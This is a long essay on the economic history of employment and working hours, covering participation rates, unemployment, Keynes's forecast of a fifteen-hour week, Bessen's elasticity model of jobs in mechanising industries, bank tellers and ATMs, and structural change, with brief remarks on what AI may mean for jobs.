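Half of the two-century rise in the ratio came after 1960. According to Carter, the ratio fell only between 1929 and 1966, which she attributes to immigration restrictions, the Depression and the baby boom. The baby boom lowered the ratio by adding children to the population, without putting adults out of work, and raised it again when those children grew up. About two in five Americans were under 15 in 1850, compared with one in five in 2000, so the fall in births alone would have raised the ratio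 substantially.

Current official ratios use other denominators, which differ between countries. The UK's Office for National Statistics reports that 75.1 per cent of people aged 16 to 64 were in work in May to July 2026. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reports 59.3 per cent for October, but its denominator is everyone aged 16 and over, including pensioners, except people in the armed forces or in institutions such as prisons. As a share of the whole population, employment is almost the same in the two countries, at about 49 per cent in the UK and 48 per cent in the US.

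The American figure was higher in 2000, at 64.7 per cent of people aged 16 and over. Most of the fall since then reflects ageing. Among people aged 25 to 54, the share in work has recently been within a percentage point or two of its 2000 peak.

### People the counts miss, and people they should not flatter

American labor force participation rates for 1800 are estimates, because nobody measured participation at the time. Weiss divided each state's census population into free men, free women, free boys and girls aged 10 to 15, and enslaved people aged 10 and over, then multiplied each group by the estimated share who worked. Lebergott had used the same method with constant national shares. Changes in the estimated rate before the Civil War therefore mostly reflect changes in the mix of these groups, and are little evidence of whether any one group was working more.

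Slavery raises the early figures because slaveholders forced people to work. Lebergott's estimates imply that in 1860 about 59 per cent of all enslaved people, including children and the old, were in the labour force, compared with 32 per cent of free people. Enslaved people made up 28 per cent of the labour force in 1800 and 21 per cent in 1860. Carter notes that participation among black Americans fell after emancipation, as freed people adopted the working patterns of free labour. The share of people in the labour force therefore doesn't by itself show whether the job market is healthy, since compulsion can keep it high and escape from compulsion can lower it.

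Undercounting of women's work distorts the series in the opposite direction. Wives on farms milked, churned, weeded and spun, and wives in towns took in lodgers and laundry, but census takers often recorded no occupation for them. The economic historian Claudia Goldin corrected the American figures for the 1890s and found almost three times as many married women working as the census had shown. Carter reports that the share of prime-age women in the labour force has more than tripled since 1800, but some of that rise comes from statisticians counting work they had previously missed.

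Much of the rise in women's employment was also a real change in what women did. Piped water, gas, washing machines and shop-bought clothes cut the hours of housework a household needed, and offices, schools and hospitals offered paid jobs. Women's move out of unpaid housework added tens of millions of people to the employment count, but probably added much less to the total of paid and unpaid work.

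Employment among children, by contrast, fell. In the British census of 1851, more than a third of boys aged 10 to 14 had an occupation. Weiss counted workers from the age of 10, whereas official American figures now start at 16. Many people now stay in education into their twenties, which lowers the share of young people in work. About three-quarters of American men aged 65 and over were in the labour force in 1880, compared with fewer than a quarter today.

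So the total stayed fairly stable despite large changes within it. Schooling, retirement and the end of slavery and child labour took people out of work. Carter judges that women's entry into the labour force more than made up for emancipation, longer schooling and earlier retirement. In Britain, movements into and out of work roughly cancelled out for 150 years. There is no economic reason why they must balance, and people were glad to see much of the lost work end.

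### Unemployment

The unemployment rate has varied widely but has no long-run trend. In Britain it averaged around 5 per cent between 1870 and the First World War, reached about 15 per cent in 1932 and stayed below 3 per cent for most of the 1950s and 1960s. It rose to nearly 12 per cent in the early 1980s, when more than 3 million people were out of work, and peaked at 8.5 per cent after the 2008 financial crisis. In July to September 2026 it was 4.6 per cent, according to official figures reported in EconoTimes' *UK Unemployment Falls to 4.6% as Pay Growth Slows in July-September* (2026).

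American unemployment was about 5 per cent in 1900, about 25 per cent in 1933 and almost 11 per cent in late 1982. In November 2026 it was 4 per cent, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). The early figures are uncertain, because statisticians inferred unemployment by subtracting estimated jobs from an estimated labour force. Lebergott estimated 18 per cent for the depression year of 1894, and the economist Christina Romer later revised that to 12. The revision changes how bad the 1890s look but not the long-run trend, since today's 4 per cent is below both estimates.

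Haldane observes that each wave of worry about machines, in the 1930s, the 1960s and the 1980s, followed a rise in unemployment and faded when unemployment fell. If machines had been leaving more and more people without work, unemployment should have been higher after each recovery than after the last. That happened in parts of Europe for about two decades after 1970, but not over the full record.

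The unemployment rate leaves out people who have given up looking for work, so it can stay flat even as a smaller share of people work. In the mid-1950s, about 97 per cent of American men aged 25 to 54 had a job or were looking for one, compared with about 89 per cent now. This decline is the most awkward part of the employment record for optimists about technology's effect on jobs. Leading explanations include falling demand for less-educated men, disability, caring responsibilities and prison records.

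The monthly figures have the same problem on a smaller scale. In October 2026, 6.0 million Americans outside the labour force said they wanted a job. Counting them as unemployed would raise the unemployment rate from 4.1 to 7.4 per cent. Another 4.8 million worked part time because they could not get full-time hours, and the official count treats them as employed, as it does anyone who did any paid work in the survey week.

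### Working time before 1870

A headcount gives equal weight to someone who works 60 hours a week and someone who works 20, so the share of people in work can stay stable while the hours they work rise or fall sharply.

People who hunt and gather often work fewer hours than farmers, but the size of the gap depends on what observers count as work. In the 1960s the anthropologist Richard Lee recorded that adults among the !Kung of the Kalahari spent about two and a half days a week getting food. He later added toolmaking and housework, which brought the total to about 42 hours a week. Aché men in Paraguay spent nearly seven hours a day just getting food.

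The Agta of the northern Philippines allow a closer comparison, because some of their camps live mainly by foraging and others do more farming. In a study that Mark Dyble and colleagues published in 2019, observers recorded what each of 359 people was doing at intervals through the day. Those who mainly foraged worked about 20 hours a week, and those who mainly farmed worked about 30. Women accounted for most of the difference, and they had about half as much leisure in the camps that farmed most as in the camps that only foraged. Farming may not explain the whole gap, because camps that farm may differ in other ways, such as how much forest they have left. The farmers' longer hours fit Bowles's finding that early cultivation returned fewer calories per hour of work than foraging.

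English records suggest another long rise in working time before and during industrialisation. Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf compared the pay of workers on yearly contracts with that of day labourers. If a year's contract paid as much as 250 days of casual work, a labourer free to choose between them probably expected to work about 250 days a year. They estimate by this method that the English worked well under 200 days a year in the decades after the Black Death, when wages were high, and around 300 by the early nineteenth century.

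Hans-Joachim Voth used a different source, the statements of witnesses in criminal trials, who often mentioned what they had been doing at the time of the crime. He estimated from thousands of such remarks that annual hours rose by roughly a fifth between 1760 and 1830, to more than 3,000. Most of the increase came from people giving up religious holidays and "Saint Monday", the custom of taking Monday off to recover from Sunday, while the working day hardly lengthened. Clerks at the Bank of England also lost holidays in 1834, when the bank cut its closures for saints' days and festivals from about 33 a year to four.

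Scholars still disagree about why people accepted the extra days of work. The historian Jan de Vries argues that they wanted new goods such as sugar, tea and printed cotton, and worked more to buy them. Others think that population growth held wages down, so families needed the extra days to afford food. The number of days worked cannot show whether the change was a choice or a necessity. Either way, early industrial growth came partly from people working more, and by 1830 new technology had not yet reduced workers' toil.

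### The decline since 1870

The trend reversed from about 1870. Michael Huberman and Chris Minns assembled annual hours for full-time production workers in *The times they are not changin'* (2007), and later series extend their data. The table gives hours per worker per year.

| Country | 1870 | 2017 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 3,284 | 1,354 | −59% |
| France | 3,168 | 1,514 | −52% |
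| United States | 3,096 | 1,757 | −43% |
| United Kingdom | 2,755 | 1,670 | −39% |

The 1870 figures cover full-time workers outside farming, while the recent ones include part-timers, so the table overstates how much full-time hours have fallen. Much of the fall happened in a few short periods. In 1919 and 1920 the normal British working week dropped from about 54 hours to 48 or fewer, and many other countries adopted the eight-hour day at about the same time. After 1950 western Europeans gained several weeks of paid holiday, while American hours changed much less from the 1970s onwards.

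Haldane puts the average British working week at about 30 hours in 2015, down from 50 a century earlier. Official figures for the summer of 2026 give a total of 1,102.6 million hours a week, or 32 for each person in work, after allowing for holidays, sickness and part-time jobs.

We can use these figures to compare growth in the number of workers with growth in hours worked. The comparison for Britain runs from 1871, when the workforce was about 12 million, to 2026. For the United States it runs from 1870, when Lebergott counted 12.9 million workers, to 2017, when 153 million people had jobs.

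| | Britain, 1871–2026 | United States, 1870–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Population | × 2.7 | × 8.4 |
| People in work | × 2.9 | × 11.9 |
| Hours per worker | × 0.60 | × 0.57 |
| Total hours worked | × 1.7 | × 6.7 |
| Hours worked per inhabitant | × 0.65 | × 0.80 |

In Britain the number of workers nearly tripled, but the total hours they worked rose by less than three-quarters. Hours of paid work per inhabitant fell by about a third. By the same calculation, they fell by a fifth in the United States, but the decline was not steady. Moses Abramovitz and Paul David, whose estimates Carter cites, found that American hours per head rose from 1800 to 1890, fell until 1966, and rose again until 1989 as women and the baby boomers took jobs.

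In Britain, employment has held steady for a century and a half while people have come to do much less paid work. This doesn't mean that shorter hours created jobs. At the 1870 working year of 2,755 hours, today's total hours would occupy only 21 million people instead of 34.5 million, but crediting shorter hours with the difference of over 13 million jobs is the lump of labour fallacy again, since it assumes that the total would have been the same whatever each person worked. People who worked the longer year would have earned more and bought more, and employers would have needed more hours of work to supply them.

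### Why people work less as pay rises

A rise in hourly pay has two opposing effects on how long people work. Each hour off now costs more in lost earnings, which is a reason to work more (the substitution effect). But workers are also richer, and richer people want more of most good things, including free time, which is a reason to work less (the income effect). Economic theory alone does not determine which effect is larger.

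A simple model makes the contest explicit. A worker earns a wage w for each of h hours and spends it all, so that consumption is c = w·h. The satisfaction from consumption and the burden of work combine as

utility = c^(1−σ) / (1−σ) − ψ · h^(1+φ) / (1+φ)

Here σ measures how fast extra consumption loses its value, φ measures how fast extra hours become more unpleasant, and ψ sets the overall dislike of work. (When σ is exactly 1, the first term becomes the logarithm of c.) The worker stops adding hours when the goods that one more hour would buy are worth just as much as the hour costs in effort:

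w · c^(−σ) = ψ · h^φ

Substituting w·h for c and solving for hours gives

h = constant × w^(−(σ−1)/(σ+φ))

If σ equals 1, the exponent is zero, the income and substitution effects cancel, and hours stay the same as wages rise. If σ is above 1, hours fall. With σ = 1.75 and φ = 2, the exponent is −0.75/3.75, or −0.2, so each doubling of the wage cuts hours by 13 per cent.

For decades, most models of economic growth assumed that the income and substitution effects cancel exactly, largely because American working hours had looked flat since the Second World War. In *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future* (2020), Timo Boppart and Per Krusell argued that post-war America was the exception. Across countries and over a longer history, hours have fallen by a little under half a per cent a year. Boppart and Krusell identified all the preferences under which hours fall and productivity grows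 at constant rates, and in every case the income effect is slightly stronger than the substitution effect.

The British record is close to the worked example. Since 1870, output per hour has risen roughly tenfold and hours per worker have fallen by 40 per cent, which is the fall an exponent of −0.22 implies. In growth rates, people have taken about a fifth of productivity growth as free time and the rest as goods and services. When productivity rises by 2 per cent a year, hours fall by about 0.4 per cent and consumption per worker rises by about 1.6 per cent.

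That fraction determines how much shorter hours can do to sustain employment. If output per hour doubles and the working year shrinks by 13 per cent, output per worker still rises by 74 per cent. Unless people buy the extra output, fewer of them will have jobs. Shorter hours have absorbed a minority of the labour that productivity growth saved, and the rest of the adjustment had to come from increased demand.

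Evidence from other settings supports a modest income effect. Alexander Bick, Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln and David Lagakos found in household surveys that adults in poor countries work about 50 per cent more hours a week than adults in rich ones. Countries differ in many ways besides wages, but lottery wins are close to an experiment. David Cesarini and colleagues found that Swedish winners cut their yearly earnings by about 1 per cent of the prize. Someone who won a million kronor earned about 11,000 kronor a year less, and most winners kept their jobs.

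Preferences alone do not explain the fall in hours, since few workers in 1900 could choose their own. An employer who needs a whole shift on the line at once cannot let each worker leave at a different time. Unions struck for the eight-hour day, and parliaments limited hours, first for children and women in factories and later more widely. But richer workers were better able to insist on shorter hours and could better afford the lost pay, so law and rising wages probably reduced hours together. The differences in hours between rich countries are too large for wages alone to explain. Germans, for example, work about 400 fewer hours a year than Americans. The usual explanations are taxes, unions and holiday laws.

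The same theory explains why women took paid jobs while men's hours were falling. A rise in a woman's own wage had no income effect if she had no earnings, so it only gave her a reason to start paid work. A rise in her husband's pay had the opposite effect, since it made the household richer without her taking a job. As women's pay and job prospects improved and housework took less time, the reasons to take a job outweighed the effect of husbands' higher pay.

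### Keynes's fifteen hours

John Maynard Keynes published *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* in 1930, during the slump. He described a "new disease", technological unemployment, which arises when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it, but he thought it was temporary. He predicted that within a hundred years the standard of living in the leading countries would be four to eight times as high, if they avoided major wars and rapid population growth. The problem of getting enough to live on would then be solved or nearly solved. People would still want some work to feel content, so he proposed sharing what remained in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week.

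Keynes's forecast for incomes has held up well, despite a world war and a growing population. By the early twenty-first century, output per person in Britain and the United States was already between four and five times its 1930 level. His forecast for working hours was far too low. Haldane notes that the working week fell, as Keynes expected, but nowhere near to 15 hours, and that the leisure classes are no larger than they were a century ago.

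Keynes's forecast of a 15-hour week was too low because people take only a fraction of growth as leisure. If weekly hours vary with pay raised to the power −0.2, a 48-hour week in 1930 falls to 36 hours when pay rises fourfold and to 32 when it rises eightfold, which is close to what happened. Pay would have to rise more than 300-fold to bring the week down to 15 hours. Keynes assumed, in effect, that people's wants would be largely satisfied at a few times the income of 1930, and that they would then take nearly all further gains as time off.

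People kept wanting more income for several reasons. Keynes distinguished absolute needs from needs that people feel only when others have more, and he accepted that the second kind might be insatiable. He seems to have underestimated how much spending is of that kind. The price of a house near a good school depends on what other families will pay, so a household that cuts its hours while its neighbours do not may be outbid. There were also new things to buy, including air travel, central heating and most of modern medicine.

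The relationship between pay and hours also reversed. The economic historian Dora Costa found that the worst-paid American workers had the longest days in the 1890s, but by the 1990s the best-paid did. Many professionals work long hours because they like their work or are competing for promotion. In the United States, employers also pay for health insurance per worker, not per hour, which makes one person working 40 hours a week cheaper than two working 20.

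Keynes's forecast was less wrong about hours over a lifetime than about hours per week. Jesse Ausubel and Arnulf Grübler estimated that the average British worker put in about 124,000 hours over a lifetime in 1856 and 69,000 in 1981. Careers stayed at about 40 years while people lived longer, and most of the added years fell outside their careers. Britons now work 1.1 billion hours a week, an average of about 19 hours for everyone aged 16 and over, including students and pensioners. People have taken much of their leisure at the start and end of adult life, which the length of the working week doesn't reflect.

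Autor calculated that an average American worker in 2015 would have needed to work only about 17 weeks a year to match the average income of 1915. Average annual earnings in 1915 were $633, or about $14,700 in 2014 prices, and average weekly pay in April 2015 was $858. The calculation has the weaknesses of any price index that covers a century. Autor adds that most people would not want to work less in exchange for a 1915 income. It would also be difficult, since few employers hire for 17 weeks a year at the average wage, and housing in 2015 was not available at 1915 rents.

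## Employment inside an industry that mechanises

Some of the extra demand that kept people in work arose in the industries that mechanised. A power loom lets one weaver make as much cloth as several did before. Competing mills pass the saving on as lower prices, and customers buy more cloth. If buyers respond strongly enough to the lower price, the industry ends up with more weavers than it started with.

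### The condition

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one per cent. *AI and Jobs* (Bessen, 2018) uses it to work out when rising productivity increases employment in an industry.

Suppose an industry has L workers who each make A units a year, so that output is A · L. Competition holds the price p down to the cost of the labour in each unit, which is the wage w divided by A. If the elasticity is a constant e, buyers take k · p^(−e) units, where k reflects the size of the market. Output has to match sales:

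A · L = k · (w/A)^(−e)

If the rest of the economy sets the wage, dividing both sides by A gives

L = constant × A^(e−1)

The table shows what happens when A doubles and the price therefore halves.

| Price elasticity (e) | Units sold | Workers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | × 4 | × 2 |
| 1 | × 2 | no change |
| 0.5 | × 1.41 | × 0.71 (a fall of 29%) |

Because all the industry's revenue goes to wages in this model, employment rises only if customers spend more on the product after its price falls. For small changes, employment grows at (e − 1) times the growth rate of productivity, where e is the price elasticity of demand. If productivity grows by 3 per cent a year, employment grows by 3 per cent a year with an elasticity of 2 and shrinks by 1.5 per cent a year with an elasticity of 0.5. The elasticity determines whether employment grows or shrinks, and faster productivity growth speeds up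 the change in either direction.

The result depends on several assumptions, and the most fragile is that the price falls as fast as productivity rises. This can hold even under monopoly if the percentage mark-up stays the same, but firms that keep part of the saving as extra profit cut the price by less. If productivity doubles and the price falls by only 29 per cent, an elasticity of 2 doubles sales, and employment does not change. Wages are also rarely the only cost. If they make up half the cost of a unit and other costs per unit stay the same, doubling output per worker cuts the price by a quarter. With an elasticity of 2, sales then rise by 78 per cent and employment falls by 11 per cent.

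With trade, an industry's employment in a country need not follow that country's demand for its product. Imports let customers buy more while domestic employment falls. Exports can add jobs, because an industry that mechanises first can take customers from foreign producers as well as selling more at home. Lancashire's cotton mills sold most of their cloth abroad for much of the nineteenth century, and some of their new jobs displaced hand spinners and weavers in India as well as handloom weavers in England.

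The formula also assumes that production still needs workers. If machines do everything, employment is zero however much people buy. Bessen thinks full automation has been rare. Among the 271 occupations in the 1950 American census, he found only one, elevator operator, whose disappearance by 2010 he could attribute mainly to automation. Other occupations vanished because people stopped wanting the service, as with boarding-house keepers, or because a different technology replaced it, as with telegraph operators.

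The remaining assumption is that the elasticity is constant. Bessen's historical evidence suggests that it falls a long way as a product gets cheaper.

### Cotton, steel and cars

In *Automation and Jobs*, the longer version of his study, Bessen (2017) assembled figures for American cotton cloth from the early nineteenth century, steel from 1860 and motor vehicles from 1910. He measured output in yards of cloth, tons of steel and vehicles, and calculated productivity as output per hour of production work. Consumption per person is output plus net imports, divided by population.

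In cotton textiles, steel and cars, employment grew for decades alongside productivity and later fell. During the nineteenth century, output per hour in cotton textiles rose nearly 30-fold and Americans' consumption of cotton cloth rose 100-fold. Cotton mills had about 12,000 wage earners in 1820 and about 450,000 in 1920, according to Lebergott's counts, which Bessen uses. Steel employment kept growing until the middle of the twentieth century, and car employment peaked later still. Between 1950 and 2011, the number of production workers fell from 350,000 to 16,000 in American mills weaving cotton and synthetic cloth, and from 550,000 to 100,000 in steelworks.

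Bessen fitted a demand curve to each industry and calculated the elasticity at either end of the period.

| Industry | Productivity growth per year | Elasticity at the start | Elasticity at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton and synthetic cloth | 2.9% (1820–1995) | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 2.4% (1860–1982) | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars and trucks | 1.4% (1910–2007) | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

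At the 1995 elasticity, halving the price of cloth would have raised sales by about 1 per cent.

Bessen's explanation, in *Automation and jobs*, is that demand becomes saturated. In his account, the average adult in the early nineteenth century had one set of clothing, and families made much of their cloth at home. Cheaper cloth let people buy a second set and then a third. By the mid-twentieth century most people had enough clothes, and further price cuts mainly increased sales of curtains and upholstery.

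A model of this process ranks the possible uses of cloth by their value to buyers, who buy cloth for every use worth more to them than the price. When cloth is expensive, they buy it only for the most valuable uses, and a price cut adds many more. When it is cheap, most uses are already met, so a further cut adds few. Bessen proves that several common distributions of these values, including the normal and lognormal, make the price elasticity of demand greater than one at high prices and less than one at low prices.

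The table shows one such distribution, for a town that could use at most 1,000 yards. Competition makes an hour's pay buy an hour's output, so the price of a yard, in hours of pay, is the number of hours it takes to make. Buyers take 1,000 × exp(−price) yards. The elasticity here equals the price, so it passes through one in the third row.

| Hours to make a yard | Yards bought | Total hours of work |
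|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18 | 73 |
| 2 | 135 | 271 |
| 1 | 368 | 368 |
| 0.5 | 607 | 303 |
| 0.25 | 779 | 195 |
| 0.125 | 882 | 110 |

Employment rises fivefold and then falls most of the way back, although productivity doubles and people buy more cloth at every step. Economists call this pattern an inverted U.

Employment peaks sooner when productivity grows faster. Moving from the first row to the peak requires a fourfold gain in productivity, which takes 47 years at 3 per cent a year but less than 8 years at 20 per cent. If AI raised an industry's productivity by 20 per cent a year, the industry could hire a generation of workers and start shedding them well before mid-career. Bessen notes that faster progress brings the turning point closer, and partly for this reason he limits his conclusions about AI to 10 or 20 years from 2018.

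Bessen's curves fit the data very closely, but so would many smooth curves, because productivity rose steadily. When he replaced productivity with the calendar year in a simpler version of the model, the predictions for cloth and steel barely changed. The fit is therefore better evidence that demand levelled off than that lower prices drove its growth.

The figures also combine the effects of lower prices and higher incomes, which may have contributed about equally. Bessen argues that prices mattered far more, because output per hour in cotton rose over 800-fold between 1810 and 2011 while real GDP per head rose only 30-fold. But in his model an 800-fold gain makes cloth 800 times cheaper relative to wages, which already includes the effect of wage growth. If real wages rose about as much as GDP per head, they account for a factor of 30 and the fall in the real price for a factor of about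 27. Much of the growth in demand for cloth would then have come from progress in the rest of the economy.

A growing industry can also take work from its rivals. American factories made 538,000 carriages, buggies and sulkies in 1914 and 34,000 in 1921. Some early car buyers would otherwise have bought a horse-drawn vehicle, so the gain in car jobs overstates the gain in jobs across the economy.

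Imports explain less of the later decline than many people suppose. Bessen estimates that productivity growth that outpaced demand accounts for 71 per cent of the textile jobs and 80 per cent of the steel jobs lost between 1950 and 2011. After 1995, it accounts for only about a third of the textile losses. Most of the rest came from the collapse of American clothing manufacturing, which had bought the mills' cloth.

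Bessen also tested the theory on more recent technology. If demand is closer to saturation in manufacturing than elsewhere, computers should have eliminated more jobs there. Across 227 industries between 1984 and 2007, computer use was associated with job losses of about 3 per cent a year in manufacturing and employment growth of about 1 per cent a year elsewhere. The difference shrank and was no longer statistically significant when he corrected for the possibility that growing industries buy more computers, so the evidence gives the theory moderate support. Across industries in rich countries since 1970, the economists David Autor and Anna Salomons found that an industry's own productivity growth tended to reduce its employment, as one would expect if most large industries were already past the peak.

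### Farming

Farming had no comparable boom. American output per hour of labour in corn, oats and wheat grew by 2.3 to 2.6 per cent a year between the mid-nineteenth century and the first decade of the twentieth, a little slower than the 3 per cent a year in cotton textiles. Yet the cotton textile workforce soared while farming's share of American workers fell, so fast productivity growth is not enough on its own to destroy jobs.

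Demand made the difference, because people who can afford enough to eat do not eat much more when food gets cheaper, although they may switch from bread to meat. With a price elasticity of demand of 0.2, for example, productivity growth of 2.5 per cent a year would cut the farm labour needed per inhabitant by 2 per cent a year. Higher incomes did little to make up for this, because families spend a smaller share of their budgets on food as they get richer, as the statistician Ernst Engel documented in 1857. Autor points out that the share of household income spent on food fell even as farm productivity rose greatly.

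Population growth and exports delayed the effect of mechanisation on the number of farm workers. The number of Americans working on farms kept rising until about 1910, long after their share of the workforce had begun to fall. The number fell once population growth slowed and tractors arrived.

### Bank tellers and cash machines

For about a decade, the cash machine, or ATM, was the standard example of a machine that did not destroy the job it automated. American banks began installing them in the 1970s to do a teller's most common tasks. Oks (2026) reports in *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did* that a transaction cost the bank 27 cents at a machine and $1.07 at the counter. Autor reports that the number of machines grew from about 100,000 in 1995 to about 400,000 in 2010.

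Bessen reconstructed the history of teller employment from scattered records, and blogs including Conversable Economist, in *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015), reported his findings. From 1988 to 2004 the typical city branch cut its teller staff by over a third. But branches had become cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them to compete for customers, and cities ended the period with over 40 per cent more branches. Tellers also spent less time counting cash and more time selling credit cards, loans and investments, which banks called "relationship banking". Autor puts total teller employment at about 500,000 in 1980 and 550,000 in 2010.

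Teller employment grew less than the story suggests. Between 1988 and 2004, the number of tellers per urban branch fell by a third while the number of urban branches rose by 40 per cent, so the total number of tellers in urban branches probably fell by about 7 per cent. The overall rise from 500,000 to 550,000 tellers must have come from other years or from branches outside cities. That rise was 10 per cent over three decades, while the American labour force grew by more than 40 per cent.

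It is also unclear how many of the new branches the machines caused. During the same period, states lifted long-standing limits on where banks could open branches. *The Decline of Bank Branching* (Narayanan, Ratnadiwakara and Strahan, 2025) attributes the earlier expansion mainly to this deregulation. If this is right, cash machines reduced the work in each branch, while much of the offsetting demand for labour came from a legal change that had little to do with technology. Other occupations cannot count on a similar change when machines take over some of their work.

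### Tellers since 2010

Teller employment has since fallen well below its level in 1980.

| Year | Tellers in the United States |
|---|---|
| 1980 | about 500,000 |
| 2007 | 607,960 |
| 2010 | 560,000 |
| 2020 | 423,570 |
| 2023 | 340,820 |
| 2025 | 339,200 |
| 2035 (projected) | 294,500 |

The 2007 figure comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2007*, a survey of employers, and the 2020 and 2023 figures come from later rounds. The 2010 and 2025 figures come from the bureau's employment projections and show a fall of 39 per cent in 15 years. A separate survey of households, in FRED's *Employed full time*, shows a steeper decline in full-time tellers, from 332,000 in 2010 to 163,000 in 2023, then a small recovery to 183,000 in 2025.

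Official forecasters did not predict the decline in bank tellers. In its 2012 handbook, the Bureau of Labor Statistics noted that online and mobile banking would reduce visits to the counter, yet it projected 567,300 tellers for 2020. The actual number was about a quarter lower, although it was counted in May 2020, early in the pandemic.

Once customers could pay by card, check a balance and deposit a cheque by photographing it with a phone, many had little reason to visit a branch. The number of branches peaked at more than 90,000 around 2010 and then fell by roughly 20,000, according to the Richmond Fed (2025). Narayanan and colleagues found from mobile-phone location data that people in better-educated areas visited branches less often, and banks were more likely to close branches there. These customers were also quicker to move their savings to get higher interest, which made their deposits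 less profitable. Closures sped up after about 2015 and again after the pandemic. In the Netherlands, banks have closed 85 per cent of their branches.

Oks argues that the iPhone reduced teller employment, which the cash machine had not done, because the phone made the branch unnecessary while the cash machine only took over tasks inside it. This explains why the trend turned, but only part of the fall. Between 2010 and 2023 the number of branches fell by about a fifth and the number of tellers by nearly two-fifths, so the number of tellers per branch also fell by about a fifth. Closures and thinner staffing contributed roughly equally. In the *Tellers* page of its current handbook, the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects both to continue, with improved cash machines issuing debit cards and tellers serving several branches by video.

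Bessen attributes the job losses in cloth and steel to demand being largely satisfied, but the teller boom ended for a different reason. Americans still had uses for banking, but they found a substitute for the branch. Bessen's model leaves out this possibility because it assumes that no close substitute is improving quickly. An industry can therefore lose jobs while demand for the underlying service is still growing.

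People still cite the first half of the bank teller story to calm fears about AI. US Vice-President J. D. Vance told the *New York Times* that there are more tellers today than when the cash machine was created, and that they earn fairly good wages, but there are about a third fewer than in 1980. Their median pay in 2025 was $43,030, 16 per cent below the median for all occupations. In August 2026 Vanguard's chief economist described AI and jobs as still in "an ATM phase" (Schickling 2026, *Vanguard Chief Economist*). *What Bank ATMs Teach Us About AI*, a newspaper column from Creators, draws a similar lesson. Other writers now cite radiologists, whose numbers have grown despite software that reads scans.

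The teller case is good evidence that a machine can take over much of an occupation's routine work for decades without reducing employment in it. But teller employment was already falling in 2015, when economists were citing it as an example, so the case is poor evidence that the occupation is safe. Autor warned at the time that it should not be taken as typical. Anyone who uses it to predict how AI will affect paralegals, for example, has to argue that clients will buy much more legal work as it gets cheaper and that they will still need paralegals to get it.

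The decline has been slow relative to how often tellers leave. The bureau expects the number of jobs to fall by about 4,500 a year until 2035, while about 26,800 openings a year arise because tellers retire or change occupation. Banks could make the whole reduction by hiring fewer replacements, without dismissing anyone.

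## Movement of spending and workers to other industries

Cotton mills, steelworks and bank branches all ended up with fewer workers, while total employment kept growing. Customers who paid less for cloth had money left over for other things, and the industries that made those things hired people. Economists call this movement of workers and output between farming, industry and services "structural change".

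### The hot-dog economy

The best-known illustration is the economist Paul Krugman's 1997 Slate essay *The Accidental Theorist*. It describes an imaginary economy that makes only hot dogs, whose customers always want one roll with each sausage. A worker takes two days to make either a sausage or a roll. With 120 million workers, split evenly between sausages and rolls, the economy makes 30 million hot dogs a day.

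If bakers then learn to make a roll in one day, a hot dog takes three days of work instead of four, and 120 million workers can make 40 million hot dogs a day. Rolls employ 40 million of them and sausages 80 million. This version comes from a staff blog post by the Bank of England economist John Lewis (Lewis, in *Robot Macroeconomics*). In Krugman's original, the sausage makers become more productive instead, so the two employment figures are swapped.

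| Millions | Before | Roll productivity doubles | Sausage productivity doubles too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot dogs a day | 30 | 40 | 60 |
| Workers making rolls | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| Workers making sausages | 60 | 80 | 60 |

In the middle column, bakeries sell a third more rolls with a third fewer workers. Someone who looked only at bakeries would see 20 million jobs gone and might expect every other industry to lose jobs too. Krugman thought the journalist William Greider had made this mistake in *One World, Ready or Not*, a book about global supply outrunning demand. Krugman called it a fallacy of composition, which means assuming that what is true of one part is true of the whole.

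Lower prices create the new sausage jobs. If wages are the only cost, the improvement cuts the price of a hot dog from four days' pay to three. Everyone can then afford a third more hot dogs, and making the extra sausages takes 20 million more workers.

The example assumes full employment, so it cannot prove that full employment will last. If customers kept buying 30 million hot dogs, the economy would need only 90 million workers. Krugman answers that whatever an economy sells becomes somebody's income, so people can afford to buy all that it makes. Demand falls short when people try to hold more cash than there is, and he thinks governments can usually fix this by issuing more money. The 1966 commission was optimistic about automation on much the same condition, that governments maintain demand.

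The example also leaves out the owners of machines, who might spend their gains differently from workers. It assumes that bakers can make sausages, though Lewis accepts that they may be out of work for a time if their skills are specific to baking.

Krugman thought recent American history fitted his story. Between 1970 and the mid-1990s, manufacturing output roughly doubled while manufacturing employment fell slightly. Service output also roughly doubled, but productivity in services hardly grew, so employment there rose 90 per cent. The economy as a whole added more than 45 million jobs.

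### Richer customers

People change what they buy as their incomes grow, and this moves workers between industries even when productivity rises equally fast everywhere. The hot-dog economy omits this effect because people there buy sausages and rolls in the same proportions however rich they are. The income elasticity of demand is the percentage rise in the quantity bought when incomes rise by one per cent. For food it is well below one, so richer households spend a smaller share of their budgets on food, as Ernst Engel documented. For travel, restaurant meals and private schooling it is usually above one.

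Suppose that output per worker doubles in every industry. Relative prices stay the same and everyone's real income doubles. If an industry's income elasticity is η, its customers buy 2^η times as much, and each of its workers makes twice as much, so

workers needed = old number × 2^(η−1)

If 40 of every 100 workers farm, the income elasticity of demand for food is 0.3, and both income and output per worker in every industry double, people eat about 23 per cent more food but farms need only about 25 workers. The other 15 move to other industries, whose output has to rise to two and a half times its original level to keep everyone employed.

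This movement of spending, the Engel effect, follows from arithmetic as long as people spend what they earn. If they spend a smaller share of their income on food, they must spend a larger share on something else. The income elasticities of all goods, weighted by their shares of spending, must average one. Saving does not change this if firms borrow the money to buy equipment, because the equipment also has to be made. But this does not guarantee that people, rather than machines, will make the other things.

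### Industries that machines barely improve

In 1967 the American economist William Baumol described a different reason for workers to move. He divided the economy into a progressive part, where new technology keeps raising output per worker, and a stagnant part, where it does not. His favourite example of a stagnant industry was live music, because a string quartet takes four players as long to perform today as when it was written. Orchestras still have to raise pay, or their musicians will leave for better-paid work. The cost of a concert therefore rises relative to that of a radio, a process known as Baumol's cost disease.

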